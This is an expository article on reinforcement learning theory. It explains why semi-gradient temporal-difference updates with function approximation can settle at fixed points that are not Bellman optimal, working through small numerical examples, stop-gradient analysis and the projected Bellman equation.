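# Why semi-gradient temporal-difference updates can settle at fixed points that are not Bellman optimal

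## Value functions, Bellman equations and learning by bootstrapping

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with making sequences of decisions by trial and error. A TD method estimates the value of each state, meaning how much reward will follow from it. It corrects each estimate toward a training target that combines the next reward with the current estimate of the next state's value. Basing the target partly on a current estimate is called bootstrapping.

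TD methods reach the correct values under mild conditions when a table holds a separate number for every situation. Most problems of interest have too many situations for a table, so practitioners use a model with adjustable weights, often a neural network. They usually train it with a "semi-gradient" update, which treats the bootstrapped target as a constant when differentiating. With such a model, training can settle on estimates that violate the Bellman equations, which define the correct values.

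### States, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s. An agent, the decision-maker, takes an action a and receives a reward with expected value r(s, a). The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The definitions below assume finitely many states and actions.

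A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts as about 0.35.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Its value function v_π assigns to each state the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

v_π(s) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, follow π ]

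The Q-function q_π(s, a), or action-value function, is the same expectation when the first action is a and all later actions follow π. Estimating v_π for a given policy is called policy evaluation, and finding the best policy is called the control problem.

### The two Bellman equations

The sum above contains a discounted copy of itself. After one step, what remains is the value of the state the agent has reached, multiplied by γ. Hence

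v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) v_π(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation for π, which gives one linear equation per state. In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) solve it for a five-by-five grid on which the agent moves in each of four directions with equal probability and γ is 0.9. The centre cell has value 0.7, and its neighbours have values 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0.75. Leaving the centre brings no reward, so the equation gives the centre a value of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which matches 0.7 to the one decimal place the book prints.

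For control, let Q∗(s, a) be the largest q_π(s, a) that any policy achieves. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) max_{a′} Q∗(s′, a′),

in which a maximum over next actions replaces the average over the policy's own choices. An agent that has Q∗ needs no look-ahead. In each state it can take any action with the highest Q∗, and that choice is optimal in the long run.

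The right-hand side of each Bellman equation defines an operator. T_π maps any function V to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for π, with V in place of v_π, and T does the same for any Q with the optimality equation. A function solves a Bellman equation if the corresponding operator leaves it unchanged. The Bellman error is the expected bootstrapped target minus the current estimate, which is T_πV(s) − V(s) at a state or TQ(s, a) − Q(s, a) at a state–action pair.

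A Q-function is Bellman optimal when its Bellman error under T, the operator with the maximum, is zero at every state–action pair. The Q-function of a mediocre policy satisfies that policy's own Bellman equation exactly but is not Bellman optimal. When the task is only to evaluate a policy π, the corresponding condition is V = T_πV.

### Why each equation has one solution

Measure the distance between two value functions by their largest disagreement, ‖V₁ − V₂‖∞ = max_s |V₁(s) − V₂(s)|, and apply T_π to both. The rewards cancel, which leaves

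|T_πV₁(s) − T_πV₂(s)| = γ |Σ_{a,s′} π(a|s) p(s′|s, a) [V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)]| ≤ γ ‖V₁ − V₂‖∞,

because a weighted average of several numbers is never larger in size than the largest of them.

The proof for T needs one more step because T takes a maximum over actions. Suppose a′ maximizes Q₁ in s′. Then max Q₁ − max Q₂ is at most Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₂(s′, a′), since Q₂'s maximum is at least Q₂(s′, a′). The same argument works with Q₁ and Q₂ swapped, so the two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between the functions. The averaging argument then gives ‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖∞ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞.

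An operator with this property is a γ-contraction. It cannot have two fixed points, because applying it would leave both unchanged but also bring them closer together. The Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, as Ding (2026) shows for both V and Q in *Reinforcement Learning*. Applying T repeatedly, which is called value iteration, converges to Q∗ from any starting point. After k rounds, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial value. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this rate for both value iteration and policy iteration.

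The contraction also ties Bellman error to accuracy. By the triangle inequality, ‖Q − Q∗‖∞ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖∞ + ‖TQ − TQ∗‖∞, and the last term is at most γ‖Q − Q∗‖∞. Rearranging gives

‖Q − Q∗‖∞ ≤ ‖TQ − Q‖∞ / (1 − γ).

So a Bellman error that is small everywhere guarantees good values, though at γ = 0.99 the values may be wrong by up to a hundred times the Bellman error. Adding the same constant to every entry of Q∗ produces this ratio. The guarantee requires the largest error over the whole table to be small. Fitting a model to data usually means making an average error small, which the argument above does not cover.

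### Learning from experience in a table

Value iteration needs the probabilities p. TD learning needs only experience. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the simplest version, TD(0), changes one entry of the table:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

Here α is a small positive step size, and the quantity in brackets is the TD error. When actions are drawn from π, the average TD error over the possible actions, rewards and next states from s is the Bellman error at s.

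Sutton and Barto illustrate the update with a drive home, where the rewards are elapsed minutes and there is no discounting. On leaving the highway, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. The bootstrapped target for the earlier estimate is therefore 20 minutes, and the driver can compute the TD error of 5 minutes while still behind the truck. The trip from the highway exit actually took 23 minutes, so a method that waits until arrival to update would have used an error of 8 minutes.

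Q-learning applies the same idea to the optimality equation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

*On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) describes Q-learning as value iteration with samples in place of known probabilities. Samples can replace the probabilities because the maximum in the equation for Q∗ is inside the average over next states, so a single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the target implied by the current table. In the equation for optimal state values, the maximum is outside the average, so one sample is not enough for an unbiased estimate.

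Both updates converge with probability 1 to the solution of their Bellman equation if every entry keeps receiving updates and, for each entry, the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved this for Q-learning in *Q-learning*, and Jaakkola and colleagues gave a proof that also covers TD learning. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the sampling noise die away. Steps of 1/n, where n counts the updates to an entry, meet both conditions, but steps of 1/n² shrink too fast. In an engine-replacement example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), TD(0) with 1/n² steps stalled short of the exact values over 20,000 steps because the step sizes had become too small.

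That kind of stall is a fault of the step sizes and has an easy cure. The failures that concern semi-gradient methods are different, and a closer look at the table shows why it escapes them. Let d(s, a) be the long-run share of updates that fall on the pair (s, a). Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, who wrote a convergence proof for Q-learning that the proof checker Lean has verified, works with the average update under this distribution. For a given table Q, the entry at (s, a) changes on average by

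α · d(s, a) · [ TQ(s, a) − Q(s, a) ].

As long as d(s, a) is positive for every state-action pair, the expected update is zero only where the Bellman error is zero. An entry with few visits is updated slowly, but the choice of d doesn't change the fixed point, because each state-action pair has its own entry that can be adjusted to remove its Bellman error.

### Shared weights and the sampling distribution

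Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹, or roughly 10¹⁷², configurations. In the MIT lecture slides *Approximate value-based RL*, Wu (2024) puts the number of atoms in the observable universe between 10⁷⁸ and 10⁸². A table with a value for every configuration would therefore be too large to store. Function approximation replaces the table with a model that has fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, so changing one state's value changes others.

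The simplest such model is linear:

V_w(s) = x(s)ᵀw = x₁(s)w₁ + … + x_K(s)w_K.

The features x(s) are K fixed numbers that describe the state, and w holds the K weights that learning adjusts. A table is the special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. A neural network is a nonlinear V_w, and training changes both its features and the weights that combine them.

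When states share weights, improving the estimate in one state can worsen it in another, and the outcome depends on how often each state appears in the data. The sampling distribution d gives the share of the data, d(s), that comes from each state s. In on-policy learning, the data come from the policy whose values the agent wants, and d(s) is the fraction of time that this policy spends in state s in the long run. In off-policy learning, the data come from another policy or from a stored buffer of past experience, and d may be quite different.

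Q-learning is off-policy even in a table, because it learns the values of the optimal policy from data generated by a different one. Sutton and Barto show this with an agent that must walk past a cliff. The reward is −1 for each ordinary step and −100 for a fall. The agent explores by choosing its action at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes falls. Q-learning still learns the values of the optimal path, which runs along the edge, because its target uses the maximum value over the next actions, even when the agent's next action is random.

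### Two measures of error

With fewer weights than states, the model usually cannot represent v_π exactly, and one needs a way to say how good an approximation is. The value error is the distance between the estimated and the true values, weighted by d:

‖V_w − v_π‖_d = √( Σ_s d(s) [ V_w(s) − v_π(s) ]² ).

The mean squared Bellman error averages the squared Bellman error over the same distribution:

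MSBE(w) = Σ_s d(s) [ T_πV_w(s) − V_w(s) ]².

For Q-functions the sums run over state–action pairs, and for control T takes the place of T_π and Q∗ that of v_π.

Value error measures how far the estimates are from the true values, while mean squared Bellman error measures how consistent the estimates are with one another, given the rewards. If the true value function lies in the model's function class (the realisable case), the same weights bring both errors to zero. Otherwise, the weights that minimise one do not necessarily minimise the other.

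A two-state example is enough to separate them. State A leads to state B with reward 0, B leads to the end of the episode with reward 1, and γ = 0.5. The true values are 0.5 for A and 1 for B. Suppose the model has a single weight w, which serves as the estimate for both states, and the data contain both equally often. The squared value error is

½(w − 0.5)² + ½(w − 1)²,

which is smallest at w = 0.75, halfway between the true values. The Bellman error at A is 0.5w − w = −0.5w, and at B it is 1 − w, since the value after the end is zero. The mean squared Bellman error is therefore

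½(0.5w)² + ½(1 − w)²,

which is smallest at w = 0.8. Neither choice solves the Bellman equation. A zero Bellman error at A would require w = 0, and at B it would require w = 1.

Larger problems also have one Bellman equation per state and only K weights, so in general no setting of the weights satisfies every equation. The convergence proofs for tables do not carry over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists assuming that they do among the common pitfalls of the field, and Wu warns that approximate TD learning may diverge even when the task is only to evaluate a fixed policy. In the two-state example, a TD update still moves w after every step, by an amount proportional to the TD error in the state just left. Does w converge, and if so, does it converge to 0.75, which fits the true values best, to 0.8, which makes the estimates most consistent, or to some other number?

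## What the semi-gradient update does and where it stops

In the two-state example w converges, but to neither 0.75 nor 0.8. The expected update is α times the average of the Bellman errors at A and B, or

α · ½ [ −0.5w + (1 − w) ] = α · ½ (1 − 1.5w),

which is zero at w = 2/3. It is positive below 2/3 and negative above, so small steps bring w close to 2/3 from any starting point. The Bellman error there is −1/3 at A and +1/3 at B. Learning stops because the two errors cancel, although neither is zero. The mean squared Bellman error is 0.111, against 0.1 at w = 0.8, and the squared value error is 0.069, against 0.0625 at w = 0.75. TD learning has minimised neither of them.

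### Two copies of the weights

To find out what the update does in general, give the prediction and the target separate weights:

L(w, w̄) = ½ Σ_s d(s) [ T_πV_w̄(s) − V_w(s) ]².

The weights w produce the prediction, and the weights w̄ produce the target. L(w, w) is half the mean squared Bellman error. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss to describe TD learning as a series of regression problems, each with its own frozen target.

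Hold w̄ still and differentiate with respect to w:

∇_w L(w, w̄) = −Σ_s d(s) [ T_πV_w̄(s) − V_w(s) ] ∇V_w(s).

Here ∇V_w(s) is the list of K partial derivatives that give the response of the prediction at s to each weight. Now set w̄ = w and reverse the sign, so as to go downhill. With B_w(s) for the Bellman error at s, the result is the expected semi-gradient update, apart from the step size:

g_semi(w) = Σ_s d(s) B_w(s) ∇V_w(s).

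The order of the two operations matters. Setting w̄ = w before differentiating gives the downhill direction of the full gradient instead:

g_full(w) = Σ_s d(s) B_w(s) { ∇V_w(s) − γ E[ ∇V_w(s′) | s ] }.

The extra term, −γ E[∇V_w(s′) | s], accounts for how the weights affect the target. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) identifies it as the part of the gradient that standard TD learning omits. Suppose the Bellman error at s is positive, so that the target lies above the estimate. Raising the estimate at s reduces the error, and so does lowering the estimate at s′. A full-gradient step combines the two. A semi-gradient step is computed to raise only the estimate at s, and any change it makes at s′ is a side effect of the shared weights.

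In code the difference is a single instruction. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, describe how libraries such as PyTorch and JAX implement a stop-gradient. The marked quantity keeps its value when the program computes the loss, but it contributes a derivative of zero when the program computes the update. Applied to the target of one observed step from s to s′, this gives

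w ← w + α [ r + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s) ] ∇V_w(s),

whose average over the data is α g_semi(w). With a table, ∇V_w(s) is 1 for the entry of state s and 0 for every other entry, and the rule becomes the TD(0) update of the previous section.

*Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (Karmakar, 2020) derives the update from the value error. The downhill direction for half the squared value error is Σ_s d(s) [v_π(s) − V_w(s)] ∇V_w(s). It has no second term because the true values v_π do not depend on the weights w. Since v_π is unknown during learning, TD learning replaces it with the bootstrapped target. The update keeps the same form even though the target depends on w, so it leaves out the target's gradient.

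The semi-gradient is also more practical because it can be estimated from a single next state, which is all that ordinary experience supplies. The full gradient multiplies the Bellman error by an average over next states, and the Bellman error itself contains such an average, so an unbiased sample of the product generally requires two independent next states from the same s.

### The two stopping conditions

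The expected semi-gradient update is zero when

Σ_s d(s) B_w(s) ∂V_w(s)/∂w_k = 0 for every weight k = 1, …, K.

This condition defines a TD fixed point. For a linear model, the derivative ∂V_w(s)/∂w_k is the feature x_k(s), so the Bellman error must average to zero under d when weighted by each feature. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the semi-gradient solution as the solution of K "moment conditions", a statistical term for equations that set an average to zero. If one of the features is constant, the average Bellman error is also zero, so the error is uncorrelated under d with every direction in which the model can move. Without a constant feature, the weighted averages are still zero, but the correlations may not be.

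Ordinary least-squares regression obeys a similar rule, since its residuals have zero average product with every explanatory variable. In regression this identifies the best fit, because the data are fixed while the coefficients change. In TD learning the targets change with the weights, so at a fixed point of a linear model the weights are only the best fit to the targets they produce. The next section restates this as a projection. Other weights, with other targets, may well have a smaller Bellman error.

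The fixed-point condition allows large Bellman errors to remain. A model with 1,000 states and ten weights has 1,000 Bellman errors, but they have to satisfy only ten equations. The errors can be any size as long as they cancel in each of the ten weighted averages.

Full-gradient learning stops at a stationary point of L(w, w), where

Σ_s d(s) B_w(s) { ∂V_w(s)/∂w_k − γ E[ ∂V_w(s′)/∂w_k | s ] } = 0 for every k.

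These are again K equations, so satisfying them does not guarantee zero Bellman error either. For a linear model that evaluates a fixed policy, L(w, w) is a convex quadratic, so every stationary point minimises it. A neural network's loss can also have stationary points that are not global minima.

Weights with zero Bellman error everywhere satisfy both sets of equations, so in a realisable problem the true values are a stopping point for either method. The equations alone don't guarantee that learning will reach them.

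In a table where every state appears in the data, the true values are the only stopping point for both. The previous section showed this for the semi-gradient. The full-gradient condition for the entry of state j is

d(j)B(j) = γ Σ_s d(s) p_π(j|s) B(s),

where p_π(j|s) is the probability that policy π leads from s to j. Taking absolute values and adding over j gives Σ_j d(j)|B(j)| ≤ γ Σ_s d(s)|B(s)|, since the probabilities out of each state add up to at most 1. With γ below 1, a sum can be no larger than γ times itself only if it is zero. The two methods can therefore end at different estimates only when states share weights or some states are missing from the data.

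### A chain on which learning raises the Bellman error

In the first example, the semi-gradient update stopped fairly close to the best available weight, but it does worse on a second chain of two states. State 1 moves to state 2 with reward 1, and state 2 returns to itself forever with reward 0. The discount factor is 0.5, so the true values are 1 for state 1 and 0 for state 2. The model has one weight, w, and the states have features 1 and 2, so the estimates are w and 2w. Both states appear equally often in the data by choice, since following the chain would soon produce only state 2.

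The Bellman errors are

B(1) = 1 + 0.5 · 2w − w = 1 and B(2) = 0 + 0.5 · 2w − 2w = −w.

The error at state 1 is 1 for every value of w, so updating w cannot reduce it. If w rises by 0.1, the estimate for state 1 rises by 0.1. The estimate for state 2 rises by 0.2, which after discounting raises the target for state 1 by 0.1 as well.

The semi-gradient update takes no account of this effect. Multiplying each error by its feature and averaging gives

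½ [ 1 · 1 + (−w) · 2 ] = (1 − 2w)/2,

so learning stops at w = 0.5. The positive error at state 1 pushes w up until the negative error at state 2, which counts double because its feature is 2, balances it. The estimates at that point are 0.5 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, which puts the worthless state above the valuable one.

The mean squared Bellman error is (1 + w²)/2, which is smallest at w = 0. If w starts there, semi-gradient learning steadily increases the error from 0.5 to 0.625. With the full gradient, state 1 contributes nothing to the update, because its prediction has derivative 1 and its discounted target has derivative 0.5 · 2 = 1. The update is therefore ½ · (−w) · (2 − 1) = −w/2, which brings w to 0.

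| | w | Estimates for states 1 and 2 | Mean squared Bellman error | Squared value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient fixed point | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Full-gradient stopping point | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best fit to the true values | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.4 |

Here the semi-gradient solution is the worst of the three by either measure, and worse than leaving w at 0. The full gradient's solution is also poor, because it assigns zero to both states and leaves an error of 1 at state 1.

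A semi-gradient update can lower the loss against the current target and still leave the loss higher once the target is recomputed. For example, at w = 0 the loss is L(0, 0) = 0.25. With a step size of 0.2, the expected update moves w to 0.1, which lowers the loss against the old target to L(0.1, 0) = 0.2125. The next step uses a target computed from the new weight, and the loss against that target is L(0.1, 0.1) = 0.2525. The regression step reduced the loss by 0.0375, and refreshing the target added 0.04.

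The same accounting works for any differentiable model. Let ∇₁L and ∇₂L be the gradients of L with respect to its first and second copies of the weights, both evaluated at (w, w). A small semi-gradient step follows −∇₁L, and it changes L(w, w) at the rate

−‖∇₁L‖² − ∇₁L · ∇₂L.

The first part is never positive, but the second can be, and the loss rises when the second outweighs the first. On the chain, the total is w(1 − 2w)/4, which is positive for w between 0 and the fixed point at 0.5.

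In this example the update at least settles down. With γ above 5/6, the same chain drives w away from its fixed point.

### Updates that follow no gradient

If the semi-gradient does not descend the Bellman loss, perhaps it descends some other function. With a single weight it always does, since any continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative. On the chain, the update (1 − 2w)/2 is the downhill slope of

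J(w) = (w² − w)/2,

whose minimum is at w = 0.5. So semi-gradient learning on this chain is ordinary gradient descent, with every guarantee that brings, on a function nobody set out to minimise. J falls from 0 to −0.125 while the Bellman loss rises.

With two or more weights, there may be no function J whose gradient is the semi-gradient update. If a smooth J existed, the update for weight i would be ∂J/∂w_i, and its derivative with respect to w_j would be a mixed second derivative of J. Mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, so the derivative of update i with respect to w_j would have to equal the derivative of update j with respect to w_i.

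A table already breaks this rule. Return to the example with states A and B, but give each state its own entry. The expected updates are

½ (0.5V(B) − V(A)) for A and ½ (1 − V(B)) for B.

The update for A changes by 0.25 per unit of V(B), because A's target contains V(B), but the update for B does not depend on V(A). Because these dependencies are unequal, the two updates are not the gradient of any function. V(B) still converges to 1 and V(A) to 0.5, which are the correct values.

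Karmakar applies the test to linear TD(0) for a single observed transition. The two responses differ by

γ [ x_i(s′)x_j(s) − x_j(s′)x_i(s) ],

which in general is not zero. Averaging over many transitions can make the difference vanish, for instance when the data contain as many moves from s to s′ as from s′ to s, for every pair of states. A random walk back and forth along a line has this property in the long run. A process that mostly moves in one direction does not. Asadi and colleagues state in a footnote that no function of the weights alone can have the TD update as its gradient. As a general rule that is too strong, because of the one-weight case and balanced data like these.

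The lack of an objective matters because the usual proof that gradient descent converges depends on one. Small downhill steps keep lowering the objective, so the weights cannot return to where they started. Without an objective, the weights might cycle. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* that the expected update can oscillate or diverge even with no sampling noise.

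The expected TD update can also be close to a gradient. *Unit Tests for Stochastic Optimization* (2013), which describes small test problems for optimisation algorithms, plots an example in which the expected updates are the gradient of a quadratic function, all rotated by the same small angle, so they point slightly to one side of the steepest way down. An optimiser designed for true gradients may still work with such updates, but its guarantees no longer apply, so TD learning needs its own convergence proofs.

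### What changes when the model can represent anything

The wrong answer in the chain seems to come from the limited representation rather than the stop-gradient. When each state has its own table entry, learning with the stop-gradient on the same data reaches the true values, 1 and 0. When the states share a single weight, using the full gradient still leaves a Bellman error of 1 at state 1.

Shen and colleagues prove a general version of the table result for models that can represent any sufficiently smooth function. They consider losses of the form

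½ E ‖ f(x) − SG{ T[f, y](x) } ‖²,

where x is an input, y is a random label, T is an operator that builds the target, and SG marks the stop-gradient. In TD learning, x is the state, y consists of the reward and the next state, and the target is r + γf(s′). Their theorem states that f is a stationary point of such a loss exactly when

f(x) = T[f, E[y|x]](x) for every x in the support of the data.

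In other words, the stationary points are the fixed points of the averaged target operator.

The main step of the proof adds εh to f, where ε is small and h is any smooth function, and keeps the target fixed. For TD learning, this changes the loss at first order by −ε times the average of B(s)h(s) over the data. At a stationary point, this average must be zero for every permitted h. This is the same condition as before, except that h no longer has to be a combination of K features and can be a narrow bump around a single state. If the Bellman error were nonzero at some state in the data, a bump there would make the average nonzero. So the Bellman error must be zero throughout the data.

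The theorem has several conditions:

- The model appears exactly once outside the stop-gradient.
- The target is a constant plus a term linear in the label, so that averaging over labels gives the target for the average label.
- The data distribution gives positive probability to every open region of the input space in question.
- The model and the averaged target are continuous.

Q-learning meets the linearity condition because its maximum over actions is inside the average over next states. The stationary points of TD(0) are the solutions of the Bellman equation for the policy, and those of Q-learning are the solutions of the Bellman optimality equation. Each equation has only one bounded solution, by the contraction argument of the previous section. Shen and colleagues do not count this uniqueness among their own results.

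Zero Bellman error throughout the data does not guarantee correct values when the data leave out some states. Suppose the chain has a separate entry for each state, but the data contain only transitions out of state 1. The entry for state 1 converges to 1 + 0.5V(2), and V(2) is never updated. If V(2) starts at 10, V(1) converges to 6, which gives state 1 zero Bellman error but a value that is wrong by 5. The corollaries for TD(0) and Q-learning rule this out by assuming that the data cover the whole state space, or every state-action pair.

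With unrestricted functions and full data coverage, every fixed point of a semi-gradient method is Bellman optimal. Spurious fixed points come from restricted function classes and incomplete data, and the stop-gradient alone is not enough to create them. It is less clear how far this result applies to actual networks. The theorem concerns functions, whereas a network can change only in the limited set of directions its weights allow, and Shen and colleagues warn that finite networks trained by stochastic gradient descent may behave differently. The theorem also identifies the stationary points without proving that learning reaches them.

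### A loss that needs its stop-gradient

The same authors give a case in which removing the stop-gradient does harm. It comes from generative modelling, where a common way to produce an image is to start from random noise and move it along a velocity field in many small steps. A flow map predicts where a point x at time t will be at a later time u, so that one large step can replace many small ones. A training method for flow maps called MeanFlow fits a model f(t, u, x) of the average velocity over the interval. The correct f satisfies

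f = v + (u − t)(∂_t f + ∂_x f · v),

where v is the velocity at the start of the interval, ∂_t f is the derivative of f with respect to t, and ∂_x f is its derivative with respect to position. As in a Bellman equation, the unknown function is on both sides.

The exact velocity v is not available in training, so MeanFlow replaces it with a noisy velocity, computed from one noise sample and one data sample, whose average at a given point is v. It also places a stop-gradient on the derivatives of f in the target. Shen and colleagues prove that the true flow map is then the only stationary point. They also prove that following the semi-gradient in the space of functions leads to the true flow map, even though the semi-gradient is not the gradient of any smooth function.

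Without the stop-gradient, the true flow map is no longer a stationary point. The squared loss is the sum of the squared error that MeanFlow is meant to remove and a variance caused by the noisy velocity. The target multiplies this noise by ∂_x f, so the variance depends on the model, and a full gradient reduces both parts of the loss. At the true flow map the error is already zero, but the model can still lower the variance by becoming less sensitive to position, so the full gradient moves it away. Shen and colleagues show this for noise and data that both follow one-dimensional normal distributions, where the loss has a nonzero slope at the true map. The stop-gradient treats the target's derivatives as constants, so the variance doesn't affect the expected update.

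TD learning has the same structure. At a given state, the average squared TD error is

B_w(s)² + Var[ r + γV_w(s′) | s ],

and the variance depends on the weights through V_w(s′). Differentiating the squared TD error in full therefore rewards the model for making the values of possible next states more alike, whether or not they really are. The loss L(w, w) avoids this because it averages over next states before squaring, which is why its gradient calls for two independent samples. Shen and colleagues draw the same line for MeanFlow. They attribute the failure to the simplified loss, in which the noisy velocity replaces the exact one, and regard the full gradient of a correctly specified loss as sound.

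## The fixed point for one policy on its own data

For a linear model that evaluates a fixed policy, the K stopping equations are linear in the weights, so one can solve them exactly. Let Φ be the matrix whose row for state s is x(s)ᵀ, P the matrix of the policy's transition probabilities, r the vector of expected rewards, and D the diagonal matrix with d(s) on its diagonal. The estimates are then Φw and the Bellman errors are r + γPΦw − Φw. The stopping condition becomes

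ΦᵀD(r + γPΦw − Φw) = 0,

or, after collecting the terms in w,

Aw = b, with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr.

The expected update is α(b − Aw). We can estimate A and b without knowing P, because the matrix x(s)[x(s) − γx(s′)]ᵀ from an observed transition has average A, and the vector x(s) times the observed reward has average b. *Optimality of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Linear Function Approximation* (Schoknecht, 2002) describes least-squares TD (LSTD), which solves Aw = b from these averages instead of taking many small steps. LSTD requires only that A be invertible, and it gives the same answer as the step-by-step method when that method converges.

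A two-state cycle serves as the example for this section. State 1 leads to state 2 with reward 1, state 2 leads back to state 1 with reward 0, and γ = 0.9. The true values are about 5.26 and 4.74. The features are 1 and 2, so the estimates are w and 2w, and the model has to make state 2 worth twice as much as state 1. The policy spends half its time in each state, which gives

A = ½ [ 1 · (1 − 0.9 · 2) + 2 · (2 − 0.9 · 1) ] = ½ (−0.8 + 2.2) = 0.7 and b = ½ · 1 · 1 = 0.5.

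TD learning therefore stops at w = 0.5/0.7 = 0.714, where the estimates are 0.71 and 1.43. These are far too low, and most of the error is avoidable, because w = 2.947 gives the estimates closest to the true values.

### The projected Bellman equation

For any function U, let ΠU be the representable function closest to U in the d-weighted distance. This is ordinary weighted least squares, and its solution is

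Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD,

provided that the features are linearly independent and every state appears in the data. The stopping condition can be rearranged as ΦᵀDΦw = ΦᵀD T_πV_w. Multiplying both sides by Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ gives

V_w = Π T_πV_w.

This is the projected Bellman equation. The steps also work in reverse, and *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) derives the linear system from the projection.

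On the cycle, the targets for the two states are 1 + 1.8w and 0.9w. The weight that fits them best is

[ 1 · (1 + 1.8w) + 2 · 0.9w ] / 5 = 0.2 + 0.72w.

At w = 0.714, the refitted weight is again 0.714. The targets there are 2.29 and 0.64, while the estimates are 0.71 and 1.43, so the fit is poor, but no other estimates of the form (w, 2w) fit these targets better.

### Why the fixed point exists and is stable

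State 1 contributed −0.8 to A. Raising w raises the target there faster than the estimate, so updates at state 1 alone would push w away from any fixed point. State 2 contributed 2.2, which more than offsets the −0.8. When d is the policy's own stationary distribution, the stabilising contributions always outweigh the destabilising ones. A step of the policy leaves this distribution unchanged: Σ_s d(s) p_π(s′|s) = d(s′) for every s′.

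The precise claim is that A is positive definite, meaning that zᵀAz > 0 for every nonzero vector z. (A need not be symmetric.) To prove it, write u = Φz, so that

zᵀAz = uᵀDu − γ uᵀDPu = ‖u‖_d² − γ Σ_s d(s) u(s) (Pu)(s).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum on the right is at most ‖u‖_d ‖Pu‖_d. It remains to compare ‖Pu‖_d with ‖u‖_d. The entry (Pu)(s) is the average of u over the states that can follow s, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Hence

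‖Pu‖_d² ≤ Σ_s d(s) Σ_{s′} p_π(s′|s) u(s′)² = Σ_{s′} d(s′) u(s′)² = ‖u‖_d².

The first equality is the only place where the proof uses stationarity. Putting the pieces together,

zᵀAz ≥ (1 − γ) ‖Φz‖_d²,

which is positive for every nonzero z, because the features are linearly independent and d is positive everywhere.

A positive definite matrix is invertible, so Aw = b has exactly one solution w∗. For stability, let e = w − w∗. The expected update changes e by −αAe, and the squared length of e becomes

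‖e‖² − 2α eᵀAe + α²‖Ae‖².

For a small enough step size, the middle term dominates, so the squared distance to the fixed point falls at every expected step and can serve in place of the missing objective. On the cycle, each expected step multiplies the distance by 1 − 0.7α.

Convergence under sampling noise needs a further argument. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that linear TD learning converges with probability 1 along a single endless trajectory, under the usual step-size conditions. They assume that the policy can get from any state to any other and that its visits to states are not periodic. The two-state cycle is periodic, but the proof that A is positive definite doesn't require aperiodicity, so w∗ is still unique and stable for the expected update.

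*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the limit as a point with "zero temporal difference error", but only the feature-weighted average of the error is zero. On the cycle, the Bellman errors at the fixed point are 1.57 at state 1 and −0.79 at state 2.

### How far the fixed point can be from the best fit

The best representable approximation to v_π is Πv_π. The proof above also showed that P never increases the d-weighted length of a vector, so T_π brings any two functions closer by at least a factor γ in that distance. Projection cannot move them apart again. Let V be the TD solution. The difference v_π − Πv_π is orthogonal to every representable function, so by Pythagoras

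‖V − v_π‖_d² = ‖V − Πv_π‖_d² + ‖Πv_π − v_π‖_d².

Since V = ΠT_πV and Πv_π = ΠT_πv_π, the first term on the right is at most γ²‖V − v_π‖_d². Rearranging gives

‖V − v_π‖_d ≤ ‖Πv_π − v_π‖_d / √(1 − γ²).

The value error of TD is at most 2.29 times the smallest achievable error when γ = 0.9, and at most 7.1 times when γ = 0.99. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy first gave a weaker bound in their conference paper *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1996). For one-step TD, the factor in that bound is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. In a footnote to their 1997 article, they credit V. Papavassiliou with the sharper bound.

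The cycle comes close to the limit. The value error is 3.98 at the TD weight and 1.83 at the best weight, a ratio of 2.17. Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations*, give a factor that takes the particular problem into account. With a single weight it depends only on γ and on the slope m of the refitting map, which for the cycle is 0.72:

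√( 1 + (γ² − m²)/(1 − m)² ) = √4.72 = 2.17.

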